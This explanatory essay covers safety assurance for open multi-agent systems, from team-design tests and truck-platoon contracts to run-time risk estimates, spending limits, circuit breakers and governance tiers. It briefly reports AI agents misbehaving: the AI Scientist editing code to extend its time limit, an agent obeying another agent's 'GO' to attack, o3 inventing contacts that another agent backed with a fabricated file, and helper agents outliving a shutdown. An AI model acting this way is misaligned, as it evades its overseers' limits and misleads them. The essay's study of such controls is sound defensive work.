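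Melting Pot was designed for agents trained on simple games. Concordia, a later system from the same company, lets language-model agents interact in scenarios described in words. Researchers used it for a 2024 contest whose scenarios ranged from negotiations to collective action problems. In 2025 they reported that the agents were still far from cooperating reliably in new situations, especially those that required persuading others or enforcing norms.

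These tests show whether an agent can handle some unfamiliar partners, but the results are hard to extrapolate to all of them. If an agent got through encounters with 80 different partners without a failure, the rule of three would suggest that it fails with fewer than about 4% of partners. This holds only if the 80 are a random sample of the partners it will meet. Researchers designed the partners in Melting Pot, and nobody can draw a random sample of an open system's future members because no list of them exists.

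The effect of a new partner can also depend on how the group is organised. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, mixed stronger and weaker models in teams that searched the web. Compared with teams using only the stronger model, mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower when they had a coordinator, but 2 points higher when they did not. A tester who tried the mixture in only one kind of team and assumed it would have the same effect in the other would have been wrong.

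### Predicting the best team design

Kim and colleagues also made the most direct attempt to predict untested configurations of agents from tested ones. They are the Google and MIT researchers whose teams did anywhere from 81% better to 70% worse than a single agent. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, with five designs:

- A single agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without checking them.
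- In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, and its members can also talk to each other.

One model was withdrawn before the researchers finished, which left 260 configurations. Teams did best at financial analysis, where one agent could study company filings while others studied the news and the firm's operations. They did worst at making objects in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the object, but a team used much of its budget on messages about these three steps.

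Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula to the results. It accounted for 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36%, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated added very little.

The formula was much better at choosing a design than at predicting scores. It identified the best of the five designs for 87% of the configurations left out, compared with 20% for a random choice. But these configurations came from the same six sets of tasks as the rest. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that success rates for a new kind of task are difficult to predict.

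The formula also did poorly at predicting the best configuration for newer models. Kim and colleagues tested three of these models on the web-search tasks, and for each one the formula predicted that hybrid teams would score highest, at 56%. The table shows the actual scores as percentages.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 45 | 36 | 34 |
| Independent | 35 | 40 | 36 |
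| Centralised | 48 | 44 | 48 |
| Decentralised | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| Hybrid | 39 | 44 | 40 |

With GPT-5.2, an engineer who followed the formula would have built a team that did worse than a single agent, even though the formula's predictions for the teams were off by only about six percentage points on average. When the options perform similarly, a small average error can still lead to the wrong choice.

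The best team size is also hard to predict from one case to another. Scores peaked at seven agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and at fewer with decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. The best size for quality could be different.

### How much each design amplifies errors

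Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the records of each run, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, so they don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

Final failure rates differed far less. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average, and independent teams failed 63.0%, about 1.2 times as many. Decentralised teams failed 52.3%, slightly fewer than single agents. The figure of 17.2 is also puzzling because independent agents never communicate, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them.

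The ranking still makes sense, because a coordinator that checks the work can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, and independent teams have no coordinator. For example, centralised teams left out important information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent teams. However, a coordinator that checks everything is also a single point of failure.

### Average performance and rare failures

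An error of six percentage points may be acceptable in a forecast of average scores, but the same error makes a forecast of rare failures useless, because the difference between failing once in 100 runs and once in 10,000 is less than one percentage point.

A sample large enough to estimate an average can be far too small to assess rare events. Kim and colleagues gave each configuration between 20 and 100 tasks, for about 17,000 runs in total. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs would probably have appeared only once or twice, too few times to show which configurations were prone to it.

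Average scores also count all failures equally. Recommending the wrong restaurant and deleting a customer's files each count as one failed task. If a new design halves the number of wrong recommendations but occasionally deletes files, its average score can still improve.

Even with unlimited data, a formula fitted to averages could miss rare disasters. Suppose a group of agents always fails disastrously in a situation that comes up once in 100,000 runs. This lowers its average success rate by only 0.001 percentage points, so a formula that ignores the situation fits almost as well as one that includes it. To find such a failure, engineers have to decide what would count as a disaster and search for it directly.

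## Can systems be approved one by one and then combined?

Testing a sample of combinations leaves engineers uncertain about the rest, which contracts could cover. A contract guarantees how a system will behave, provided that its surroundings meet certain assumptions. For example, a truck's contract might guarantee that it will not hit the truck in front, provided that the truck in front never brakes harder than an agreed limit.

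In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers first verify each system alone against its contract. They then check that every assumption in one contract matches a guarantee in another member's contract. If so, the whole group has the guaranteed properties without being tested as a group. Spera's theorem that safe agents can form an unsafe group applies to approvals that skip the second step.

### Two trucks in a platoon

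A platoon is a line of trucks that drive close together to reduce air resistance and save fuel. Suppose two trucks travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) under a contract with these terms:

- The front truck never brakes harder than 6 m/s², so it loses at most 6 m/s of speed each second.
- The rear truck can always brake at 5 m/s² or more.
- A radio message makes the rear truck start braking within 0.3 seconds of the front truck.

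The front truck needs at least 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. The rear truck travels 6 metres before it starts to brake and another 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it must keep a gap of 6 + 40 − 33.3 = 12.7 metres. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses a fuller version of this formula that also allows for the rear truck speeding up during the delay, which adds just over a metre to the gap.

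Without a guaranteed limit on how hard the front truck will brake, the rear truck has to allow for the hardest braking that might occur. *Provably Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (Mair and Althoff, 2023) assumes that an unknown vehicle might brake at 12 m/s². The gap between the trucks would then have to be 29.3 metres, and they would save less fuel.

The contract also removes the need to assess every possible platoon. Twenty models of truck can form 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different platoons of five. *Concept framework for the safety assessment of platooning trucks* (Op den Camp and van de Sluis, 2020) calls assessing every platoon "simply not feasible" and proposes assessing each truck as leader, follower and last in line. That makes 60 assessments for 20 models. When five trucks meet, each follower compares terms only with the truck directly in front, which takes four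 comparisons. A new model can join without anyone repeating the earlier assessments.

The conclusion still depends on the reasoning that connects the terms to safety. Reich and colleagues' formula compares only the places where the trucks stop. If the trucks swap places, the front one brakes at 5 m/s² and the rear one at 6. The rear truck then travels 39.3 metres before stopping and the front truck 40, so the formula requires no gap. But the front truck starts braking first, and the gap shrinks by 1.35 metres before the rear truck's stronger brakes make up for the delay. Trucks a metre apart would collide, even though both had kept to their terms.

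Mair and Althoff avoid this mistake by comparing the vehicles' positions at short intervals until they stop. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle simulates what would happen if it took its next planned step and then braked fully, while the vehicle in front braked fully immediately. If the simulation ends in a collision, the vehicle chooses a lower acceleration. It measures distances and speeds with its own sensors and uses the radio mainly to learn the other vehicle's braking limit, so it stays safe if messages stop. The proof assumes measurement errors stay within stated bounds.

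Vehicles can also change their agreed braking limits while driving. Before a truck can brake harder than its current limit, it must send a request to the truck behind. That truck widens the gap if necessary and then confirms, and the new limit applies only after the confirmation arrives. If the confirmation is lost, the front truck keeps its old limit. In a simulation, three trucks and two cars agreed on a common limit in about five seconds and moved closer together. When the vehicle with the weakest brakes left, the others agreed on a limit that allowed harder braking, and a later emergency stop caused no collision.

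### Promises that depend on each other

The rear truck is guaranteed not to hit the front truck if the front truck respects its braking limit. But a truck hit from behind may skid, so the front truck is guaranteed to respect the limit only if the rear truck doesn't hit it. Each guarantee depends on the other. *Composing Specifications*, by the computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, attributes this difficulty to each component being part of the others' environments.

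According to *A Logical View of Composition*, such circular reasoning is not always sound. Suppose the car at the crossroads promises to cross eventually if the van does, and the van makes the same promise about the car. If both wait forever, neither has broken its promise, so the promises don't guarantee that they will cross.

Circular reasoning can work for promises that something bad will never happen, because a system that breaks such a promise does so at a particular moment. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport require each guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption it depends on. The trucks start apart, with both promises intact. If both have kept their promises up to some step, each must also keep its promise at the next step, so neither promise is ever broken.

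The rule also closes a loophole in contracts of the form "if you always keep your promise, I will always keep mine". Under such a contract, the front truck could brake too hard on Monday and be excused because the rear truck broke its promise on Tuesday. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) uses time in a similar way for computer networks, writing it explicitly into the assumptions.

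A sound rule for combining contracts never proves anything false, but it may fail to prove that a safe combination is safe. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) show that several rules have this weakness. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) presents a circular rule that avoids it, and a way to convert circular proofs into non-circular ones. Circular promises are therefore manageable for systems with exact specifications, but it is harder to write terms that independent makers can meet.

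### Certificates with several levels

Trapp thinks it very unlikely that independently developed systems will match if each offers only one fixed set of guarantees and demands. Schneider and Trapp therefore developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. Each certificate lists several guarantees from strongest to weakest, with the conditions for each. Safety experts check all of them at design time. When the systems meet, their programs evaluate the conditions and select the strongest guarantee whose conditions are met. Some conditions are demands on other systems, and others are facts that the systems must check on the spot, such as whether a sensor is working.

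In Reich and colleagues' two-truck example, the front truck measures its speed at the wheels and also calculates it from the engine. If both methods work, it guarantees that its reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high. If the wheel measurement fails, the guaranteed limit on this error rises to 4 km/h. The rear truck can follow closely in the first case and at a wider gap in the second, provided that messages take less than 0.3 seconds and that it can determine its own speed. If either condition fails, it offers no platooning.

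If the front truck is slower than it reports, it stops in a shorter distance, so the rear truck needs more room. For the two trucks in the earlier calculation, an error of 2 km/h raises the necessary gap from 12.7 to 14.5 metres, and an error of 4 km/h raises it to 16.3 metres. Under the certificate, the trucks can lose a sensor and continue with a slightly larger gap.

Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2015), in *WAP*, describe a hay baler that takes control of the tractor pulling it. Near houses, where people might be nearby, the system needs a stricter guarantee against the tractor suddenly starting to move than it does in a remote field. If the baler can meet only the weaker guarantee, it could use satellite positioning to allow full automation only in remote fields. A default guarantee, which has no conditions, permits only very limited operation, for example without automatic steering.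 Products on the market at the time worked only for particular pairs of tractor and implement that their makers had analysed together.

Falling back to a weaker guarantee can cause new problems if many systems do it at once. If a radio fault cancelled the braking guarantees in a platoon of ten trucks, each of the nine followers would need to leave another 16.7 metres, and the platoon would grow by 150 metres. On a busy motorway, several platoons lengthening at once could slow the traffic behind them. Trading programs caused a similar problem in 2010 when each stopped trading as a precaution.

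Certificates can also include a check that two systems are independent enough to back each other up. Trapp describes a procedure that traces all the services each system depends on and looks for any they share. The suggested service names include the name of the device, so two cameras running the same software would be listed under different names and could pass. A separate test is needed to find a shared design or a shared weakness in fog.

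### What the terms leave out

A contract covers only the hazards somebody has named, so it does not solve Rushby's problem of missing requirements. If the rear truck reaches a patch of ice where it can brake at only 3 m/s², while the front truck is already on dry road, the necessary gap rises to 39.3 metres. The conditions in Reich and colleagues' example cover message delay and speed measurement but not the road surface, which Reich and colleagues handle with worst-case assumptions about braking. If the ice is worse than they assumed, every condition still holds but the trucks stay too close together.

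Burton and McDermid (2023) define the "semantic gap" in *Closing the gaps* as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification contains. They argue that this gap widens as environments become less predictable and machines take over decisions from people. Because no specification can be complete, they want systems that can also cope with events nobody foresaw.

The terms may also omit the reason the systems are working together. *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons* (2025) describes a simulated platoon in which delays opened a gap when the trucks set off again. The last truck had to accelerate hard and drive at its top speed of 30 m/s to catch up, which wasted fuel. A contract that only rules out collisions would permit this, even though the platoon's purpose was to save fuel.

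### Who sets the terms

Jakob Axelsson, who studied platoons with the Swedish truck industry, points out that nobody owns a platoon, so all potential participants have to agree on its safety requirements. Their interests may conflict. If the front truck can brake at 8 m/s² but its operator agrees to a limit of 6, its stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 25 to 33.3 metres. The truck behind can then follow more closely and save fuel, but the front truck is more likely to hit something ahead.

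Somebody also has to be responsible for the combined system. In the baler example, the makers agree that the company behind the baling program takes responsibility for all the machines working together. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) generalise this in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, where one system leads each cooperation and is responsible for its safety while it lasts. This suits a baler and a tractor, but three vehicles that meet at a crossroads have no obvious leader.

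*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) describes a central program that assigns each vehicle a stretch of free road. A vehicle that can brake safely within its space at the start of a cycle is guaranteed to adjust its speed to stay inside it. The vehicles therefore don't need agreements with each other, but they must all rely on the program and whoever runs it.

Tractors and farm implements from different makers already share a communication standard called ISOBUS, so competitors can agree on at least part of what they need. Certificates would also need standard definitions of safety properties and of the checks that machines carry out together. Trapp concedes that ConSerts cannot safely combine systems that follow different standards. The old car without a radio cannot join the agreement at the crossroads, so the other vehicles have to treat it as an unknown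 vehicle.

### Members that nobody foresaw

Kabir and Papadopoulos object that conditional schemes mostly work where engineers can foresee all possible configurations and scenarios, which they consider impossible for a typical open system. They still include ConSerts in their own approach.

The objection is too strong when applied to the members of a combination. A guarantee that a truck will brake at no more than 6 m/s² means the same whether the truck is ten years old or not yet designed. *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021) uses an even weaker assumption in its example of one vehicle following another. It assumes only that the front vehicle's speed is the rate at which its position changes. This is true of every vehicle, so the following vehicle is guaranteed to settle at the chosen distance whichever vehicle it follows. It could still collide with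 the front vehicle if that vehicle brakes suddenly, so engineers need further assumptions to guarantee safety.

Mair and Althoff's protocol shows how far such assumptions can extend to cars outside the platoon. If an unknown car cuts in, the vehicle behind it has four seconds to restore a safe distance. During this time, the vehicle assumes that the car will not brake harder than 1 m/s². If the car does, the vehicle revises the assumption, brakes as hard as it can if a collision threatens, and warns the vehicles behind it. The proof does not guarantee that the vehicle will avoid the car, because no protocol can guarantee enough room when another car cuts in too closely.

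Kabir and Papadopoulos are more convincing about scenarios. Schneider and colleagues (2024) accept that ConSerts divide an unknown context into "foreseen variants". An unknown truck is no problem if it meets a known condition, and if it fails one, the other trucks can fall back to a weaker guarantee. Contracts replace an endless list of members with a much shorter list of conditions, but engineers still have to foresee which conditions matter and may miss some.

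### Contracts for AI agents

Engineers can measure how hard a truck brakes, but they have no complete specification of how an AI agent should behave. Schneider and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem for learned components in machines, such as a program that recognises people in camera images. They explain that safe designs typically shift responsibility from the learned component to parts that engineers can check more easily.

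The same approach could work for agents. The contract for a travel-booking agent might guarantee that it never spends more than €500. If the payment system enforces this limit, the guarantee holds whatever the language model writes, and engineers only have to verify the payment system. Other terms could restrict which tools the agent uses or require its owner's digital signature for certain actions. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent treated another agent's "GO" as permission to attack. A program that checked for a signature would have rejected the "GO".

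Even simple limits on each agent may not be enough when agents are combined. Ten agents with a limit of €500 each could spend €5,000 on the same trip, so the contract also has to cover the shared budget.

Research from 2026 gives some idea of how well enforced terms work. Spera's method would let a company check a group of agents against a list of forbidden results, but only if the rules are complete and correctly applied. Paliskara and colleagues' group orders succeeded more often when the ordering system made agents read their messages first. More than a quarter of the reruns with this requirement still failed, because a program that makes an agent open a message can't make it act sensibly on the contents.

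Terms about judgement are much harder to verify. A term might require a hotel's booking agent to describe rooms honestly, but no program can check every description. Engineers could instead measure how often the agent violates the term. If each of ten agents violates its terms in at most 1 run in 1,000, the probability that at least one does so in a given run is at most 1%, even if the violations are not independent. To be 95% confident about all ten rates at once, engineers would need about 5,300 runs of each agent without a violation, or about 53,000 runs in total, however many combinations the agents can form.

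This calculation is valid only if the failure rates stay the same when the agents interact. A booking agent that is honest with polite callers might exaggerate when another agent haggles. Its contract would then have to assume that callers behave like those in the tests. That assumption is as hard to specify as the original guarantee, and someone would have to verify it for every caller's agent.

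A conditional certificate could at least limit how long an agent relies on old tests. It might let the agent make payments only while it runs the model version that engineers tested, and restrict it to looking up prices otherwise. If the supplier replaced the model overnight, the agent and every other agent that used the same model would lose permission to make payments until somebody had tested the new version.

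## What can be done while the systems are running?

Once the systems are running, engineers only need to know whether the current configuration is safe, not whether every configuration the systems could form is safe, as they would before the systems meet. Ten vehicles with three software versions each can form about 2 × 10¹⁸ configurations, but only one of these can be at the crossroads at any moment. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance, which means checking and enforcing safety while the systems operate.

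Run-time checks can use facts that nobody knew at the design stage. Schneider and colleagues want systems to judge the current situation instead of relying on worst-case assumptions. If the van is travelling at 20 m/s, it needs 66.7 metres to stop on ice, where it can brake at only 3 m/s², but 28.6 metres on a dry road, where it can brake at 7 m/s². A designer who doesn't know the road conditions has to plan for ice, but a van that measures its own grip can use the shorter distance whenever the road is dry.

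However, "now" has to include enough time to react. Braking at 5 m/s², the van takes four seconds to stop, so a check has to cover at least the next four seconds. If each of ten vehicles can brake, hold its speed or accelerate in each second, the group can behave in 3⁴⁰ (about 10¹⁹) ways, and state explosion returns unless the program simplifies the problem. One common simplification, time to collision, divides the distance between two vehicles by the speed at which they are approaching each other. If the taxi is 30 metres away and approaching at 10 m/s, the result is three seconds, whether or not the taxi is about to give way. Schneider and colleagues consider such measures insufficient because they ignore how road users interact.

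### Safety models that travel with each system

Kabir and Papadopoulos propose that every system carry a digital dependability identity, a package of models that a computer can use to work out how the system can fail and what it needs from other systems. The package can include fault trees and conditional certificates such as ConSerts. The maker creates it during design, issues it with the product and keeps it up to date. Component identities combine into subsystem identities, which combine into the identity of the whole system.

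A monitoring program on each system uses these models to watch the system's sensors for signs of trouble and try to diagnose the cause. It also exchanges information with the programs on other systems, including current states, safety guarantees, certificates and recommended actions. It can then correct its own system or alert the operator. At the crossroads, for example, the taxi's program might report a broken radar, and the van's program might then let the taxi cross first. This needs no central authority, but the makers must use compatible models, and each program has to rely on what the others report.

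Kabir and Papadopoulos demonstrate the idea on the production cell. The three robots' identities are the inputs to a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables that a program can use to calculate the probability of each one given the others. The network has three possible outputs for the current arrangement: safe, safe after rearrangement, or stop.

Kabir and Papadopoulos report six tests, in which each verdict occurred twice. In one test, every robot had at least one broken tool, but each could still do its assigned job, so the verdict was "safe". In another, the robot assigned to tighten could only drill and insert, and the network correctly indicated that a rearrangement was needed. All six verdicts agree with the matching method.

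The tests show that the network applies the cell's rules correctly in these cases, but they leave out most of what makes run-time checks difficult. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the network is given each robot's condition as a known fact, whereas a real robot would have to detect its broken tools. If each robot's report that it can do its job has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the arrangement has only about a 94% chance of working. Somebody would have to decide whether that counts as safe. Like matching, the network ignores damage to the workpiece.

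A more basic problem is that Kabir and Papadopoulos test run-time checks on a closed system, although they want such checks because nobody can list the configurations of an open one. A computer can check every combination in the cell beforehand, so the tests provide no evidence about vehicles from different makers that have never operated together.

Kabir and Papadopoulos accept that the models are likely to stop matching reality. They want the monitoring programs to check their own models, suspend certification when they find a problem, and alert the people responsible. They are also exploring the use of machine learning to repair the models. A program can detect that a truck is stopping later than the model predicts, but perhaps only after the truck has reached the ice. Suspending certification also doesn't make the group safe, because the trucks are still moving.

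### Estimating risk from moment to moment

A program can also estimate how high the risk is, instead of choosing between three verdicts. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to estimate the expected number of collisions per minute in the current conditions. The method starts from a bow-tie diagram, which engineers draw at the design stage. In the diagram, lines run from several threats to a central event, the loss of control, and from there to the possible consequences. Barriers on the lines can stop a threat from developing further.

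In the main example, the threats to a simulated driverless car are pedestrians and other vehicles. The central event is the car approaching one of them too fast. The barrier before this event is a neural network that steers by camera, and the barrier after it is a set of radar-based emergency brakes.

The program calculates the collision rate by multiplying the frequency of threats by each barrier's probability of failure. Suppose the car meets two obstacles a minute, the neural network handles 90% of them, and the brakes prevent a collision in 80% of the remaining cases. The rate is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 collisions a minute. If a camera blurs and the network handles only 60%, the rate rises to 0.16. If heavy rain also reduces the brakes' success to 50%, it rises to 0.4. The probability of at least one collision in t minutes is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate, so the risk over one minute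 grows from 4% to 33%.

The program's inputs are the weather, any known faults and the readings of several monitors. Each of the car's three cameras has one detector for blur and one for blockage. Another monitor measures how much the images differ from those used to train the neural network.

Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulations to find out how these conditions affect the neural network, with another vehicle as the only threat. They estimated the effect of each condition separately and then combined the results. The six camera detectors can give 64 combinations of readings, but this method needs only 12 estimates, one for each reading of each detector. Those 12 are enough only if the conditions act independently, and some are worse together, as fog and motion blur can be for a program that detects road lanes.

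Hartsell and colleagues then compared the estimates with what happened in 608 simulated scenes. For comparison, they used the car's average of 0.829 collisions a minute as a fixed estimate. The log-likelihood, which measures how well an estimate fits the observed collisions, was −709.8 for the changing estimates and −740.7 for the fixed one. The difference of 30.9 means the observed collisions were about 26 trillion times as probable under the changing estimates, which is strong evidence that the changing estimates reflect real differences in risk. But the advantage averages only about 5% per scene, so the estimates are far from predicting which scene will end in a collision. Estimates above one collision a minute were also too high on average.

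The calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs raised the car's average processing time from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car would travel nearly four metres in the extra time.

In a second example, a simulated underwater vehicle lost some power in one thruster. The estimated probability of a collision rose to 25%, then fell to 15% after the vehicle shifted work to its other thrusters. An operator could use such estimates to see whether a change like this had reduced the risk, but Hartsell and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

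A car that crashes almost once a minute provides plenty of accident data, but Hartsell and colleagues note that accidents with finished products often come from rare combinations of conditions, which random simulations seldom include. Their results therefore don't show whether the method could distinguish a rate of one accident per million hours from one per thousand hours.

The method would also need major changes for a group of systems, because it assumes that barriers fail independently and that each hazard develops along a single line. Its diagram cannot represent a loop, such as the one formed by the two climate units that overcorrect the temperature.

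### Limits that work without a forecast

Operators can set some safeguards without predicting what might go wrong. They can limit how much a program spends, how often it acts, how long it runs or which computers it can reach. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues recommend controlling what agents can do rather than their reasoning, much as companies require approval for large payments.

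The AI Scientist is an agent that carries out research projects by itself. In one run, it wrote code that kept restarting itself, and the number of running processes grew until people stepped in. In another, it saved so much data that it used nearly a terabyte of storage. When its experiments exceeded the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Caps on processes and storage would have contained the first two problems even if nobody had foreseen them. The third shows that limits must be kept where the agent cannot edit them.

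*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists further controls of this kind, such as having agents shut down after a set time and adding a delay before a deal becomes final. Since limits on each agent do not limit the group as a whole, the paper also proposes circuit breakers, which slow or pause the whole system when its total activity crosses a threshold.

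### How trading halts have performed

Reid and colleagues model circuit breakers on stock-market trading halts but do not examine how well those halts have worked. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day.

In the 2010 crash, the five-second pause that helped futures prices recover applied only to the futures exchange. The fall stayed just below the 10% threshold then in force, so it never triggered the market-wide halt.

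In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, falling prices triggered the 7% halt on four days. An industry working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. Trading resumed in an orderly way, but the index still fell 12% on 16 March. The effect of the halts is uncertain because nobody can rerun those days without them.

China had a much worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016, its exchanges began pausing trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the market reached the second threshold within minutes of reopening after the pause. On 7 January, it closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. It said the halts were not the main cause of the fall, but that some investors had hurried to sell as the threshold approached, which brought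 the halt on faster. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Halting only part of a market can disturb the rest. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds. The value of these funds depends on the shares they hold, so traders found it hard to judge what the funds were worth when some of those shares had also stopped trading.

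Trading halts can therefore give people time to respond, but they can also cause disturbances. Their effect depends largely on where the thresholds are and which related markets stay open. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping the thresholds for AI agents secret so that agents cannot exploit them. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, although agents could still learn the thresholds from repeated halts.

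### What monitors miss

A monitor that watches one agent at a time can miss what a group is doing. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. Opening a shared file and looking for missing data are both normal, so a monitor watching a single agent would have had little to flag. A record of which agent created the file, and from what evidence, would have made the mistake easier to find.

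Pricing programs pose a similar problem. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted them. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose by roughly 36%, although the programs could not communicate directly. Nobody could detect this by looking at one station's prices for one day.

People may also be too slow to act on a warning. When many agents need approval at once, a backlog can build up, as it did with Waymo's confirmation checks. Reviewers who fall behind may start approving requests without reading them. Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the agents down when the queue gets too long, and planting known errors to test whether reviewers notice them.

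Schneider and colleagues describe the same difficulty in cars that let drivers look away from the road but require them to take over on request. Drivers may need more time than the car's sensors can provide. At 30 m/s, a car that detects a problem 200 metres ahead will reach it in less than seven seconds, so a driver who needs ten seconds to understand the situation will be too late.

### When stopping does harm

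Kabir and Papadopoulos's "stop" verdict suits a factory, where the robots can stand still. Hartsell and colleagues also treat stopping the car as a way to make it safe. But a car that stops in a busy lane may cause a collision or block an ambulance. If a whole fleet uses the same risk estimate and the same threshold, a sudden downpour could stop all its cars at once.

Stopping software can also cause problems. Reid and colleagues warn that when an operator shuts down a coordinating agent, the helpers it started may keep running with nobody in charge. They recommend passing the shutdown on to the helpers and giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails. An agent that stops halfway through a purchase may already have paid for something it hasn't ordered. The agent's owner can restore its own records but has to ask the other company to return the money.

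### Who can act

A safeguard is useful only if somebody has the authority to use it. In a 2026 report funded by the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, sort groups of AI agents into three tiers. A group's tier depends on the two agents in it that share the least governance. In "singular governance", one organisation is in charge of every agent. In "federated governance", several organisations follow agreed rules. In "open environments", no central authority exists. The report lists many possible controls but offers little evidence of how well they work in practice, so it is more useful for identifying who can act than for choosing what to do.

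An organisation that owns all the agents can use every control, including pausing them, withdrawing their permissions and restoring an earlier state. It can also decide which configurations may form, but restricting them can make the system less tolerant of faults, as the production cell shows. The cell's nine tools can be working or broken in 512 patterns. Production can continue in 64 of these if the controller may use only one assignment of jobs to robots, and in 247 if it may use all six. With three assignments, chosen so that each robot does each job in exactly one of them, production can continue in 169. These three are enough to keep production going when any two tools break, and even all six cannot guarantee more than that. However, of the 84 possible sets of three broken tools, 27 stop production under the three assignments, compared with 6 under all six.

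A company can restrict its AI agents in a similar way. If any two of ten agents can exchange messages, there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of connection, but a fixed sequence of handovers has only one. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that some customer-service agents already worked like this. One agent passed each query to a specialist, and often only one agent was active at a time.

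Such agents are less able to deal with unusual requests. But many less restricted systems never get past the experimental stage, because risk assessors will not approve a system whose possible activities they cannot list. Companies in this position may have to choose between a restricted system and none.

Some restrictions also create new risks. Reid and colleagues warned in 2025 that using a single model throughout an organisation may make testing easier, but exposes all the organisation's agents to the same flaws.

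When several organisations run agents under agreed rules, as in an online marketplace, each company controls only its own agents. The marketplace operator can enforce message formats and quotas, delay transactions, and pause trading when many agents start to act in unison. It can also require members to report suspicious behaviour. Voluntary reporting would not be enough to stop collusion, because the companies involved profit from colluding.

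Reid and colleagues describe an invented case in which a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal by itself and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A confirmation step or a cooling-off period would have given the company time to intervene, but would also have slowed every legitimate purchase.

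Restricting the marketplace to agents that follow its rules shuts out other potential partners, including some whose software is simply incompatible. Members may also have to share information they would rather keep private, though they can sometimes limit what they reveal. In a 2025 trial run by the payment network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

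On the open internet, an organisation can limit its own agents, treat every message and outside tool as untrustworthy, and refuse to deal with unknown parties, but it cannot stop anyone else's agents. Reid and colleagues point out that no operator can halt a failure spreading across several platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

Simple limits are hard to enforce when nobody knows who owns an agent. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. A limit of 10 requests a minute per agent would let the average owner make almost 900 requests a minute.

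Reid and colleagues see two ways to operate in this tier. An organisation can give its agents a very narrow job, such as answering questions about a product catalogue, or let them do more and rely on shared standards for identity and reputation. The technical standards for identity largely exist, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. For now, the narrow option is easier to control, but it gives up much of what makes agents useful. An agent that books travel and can use only a few approved hotel chains is less likely to fall for a fraud, but it will miss the small hotel that would have suited the traveller best.
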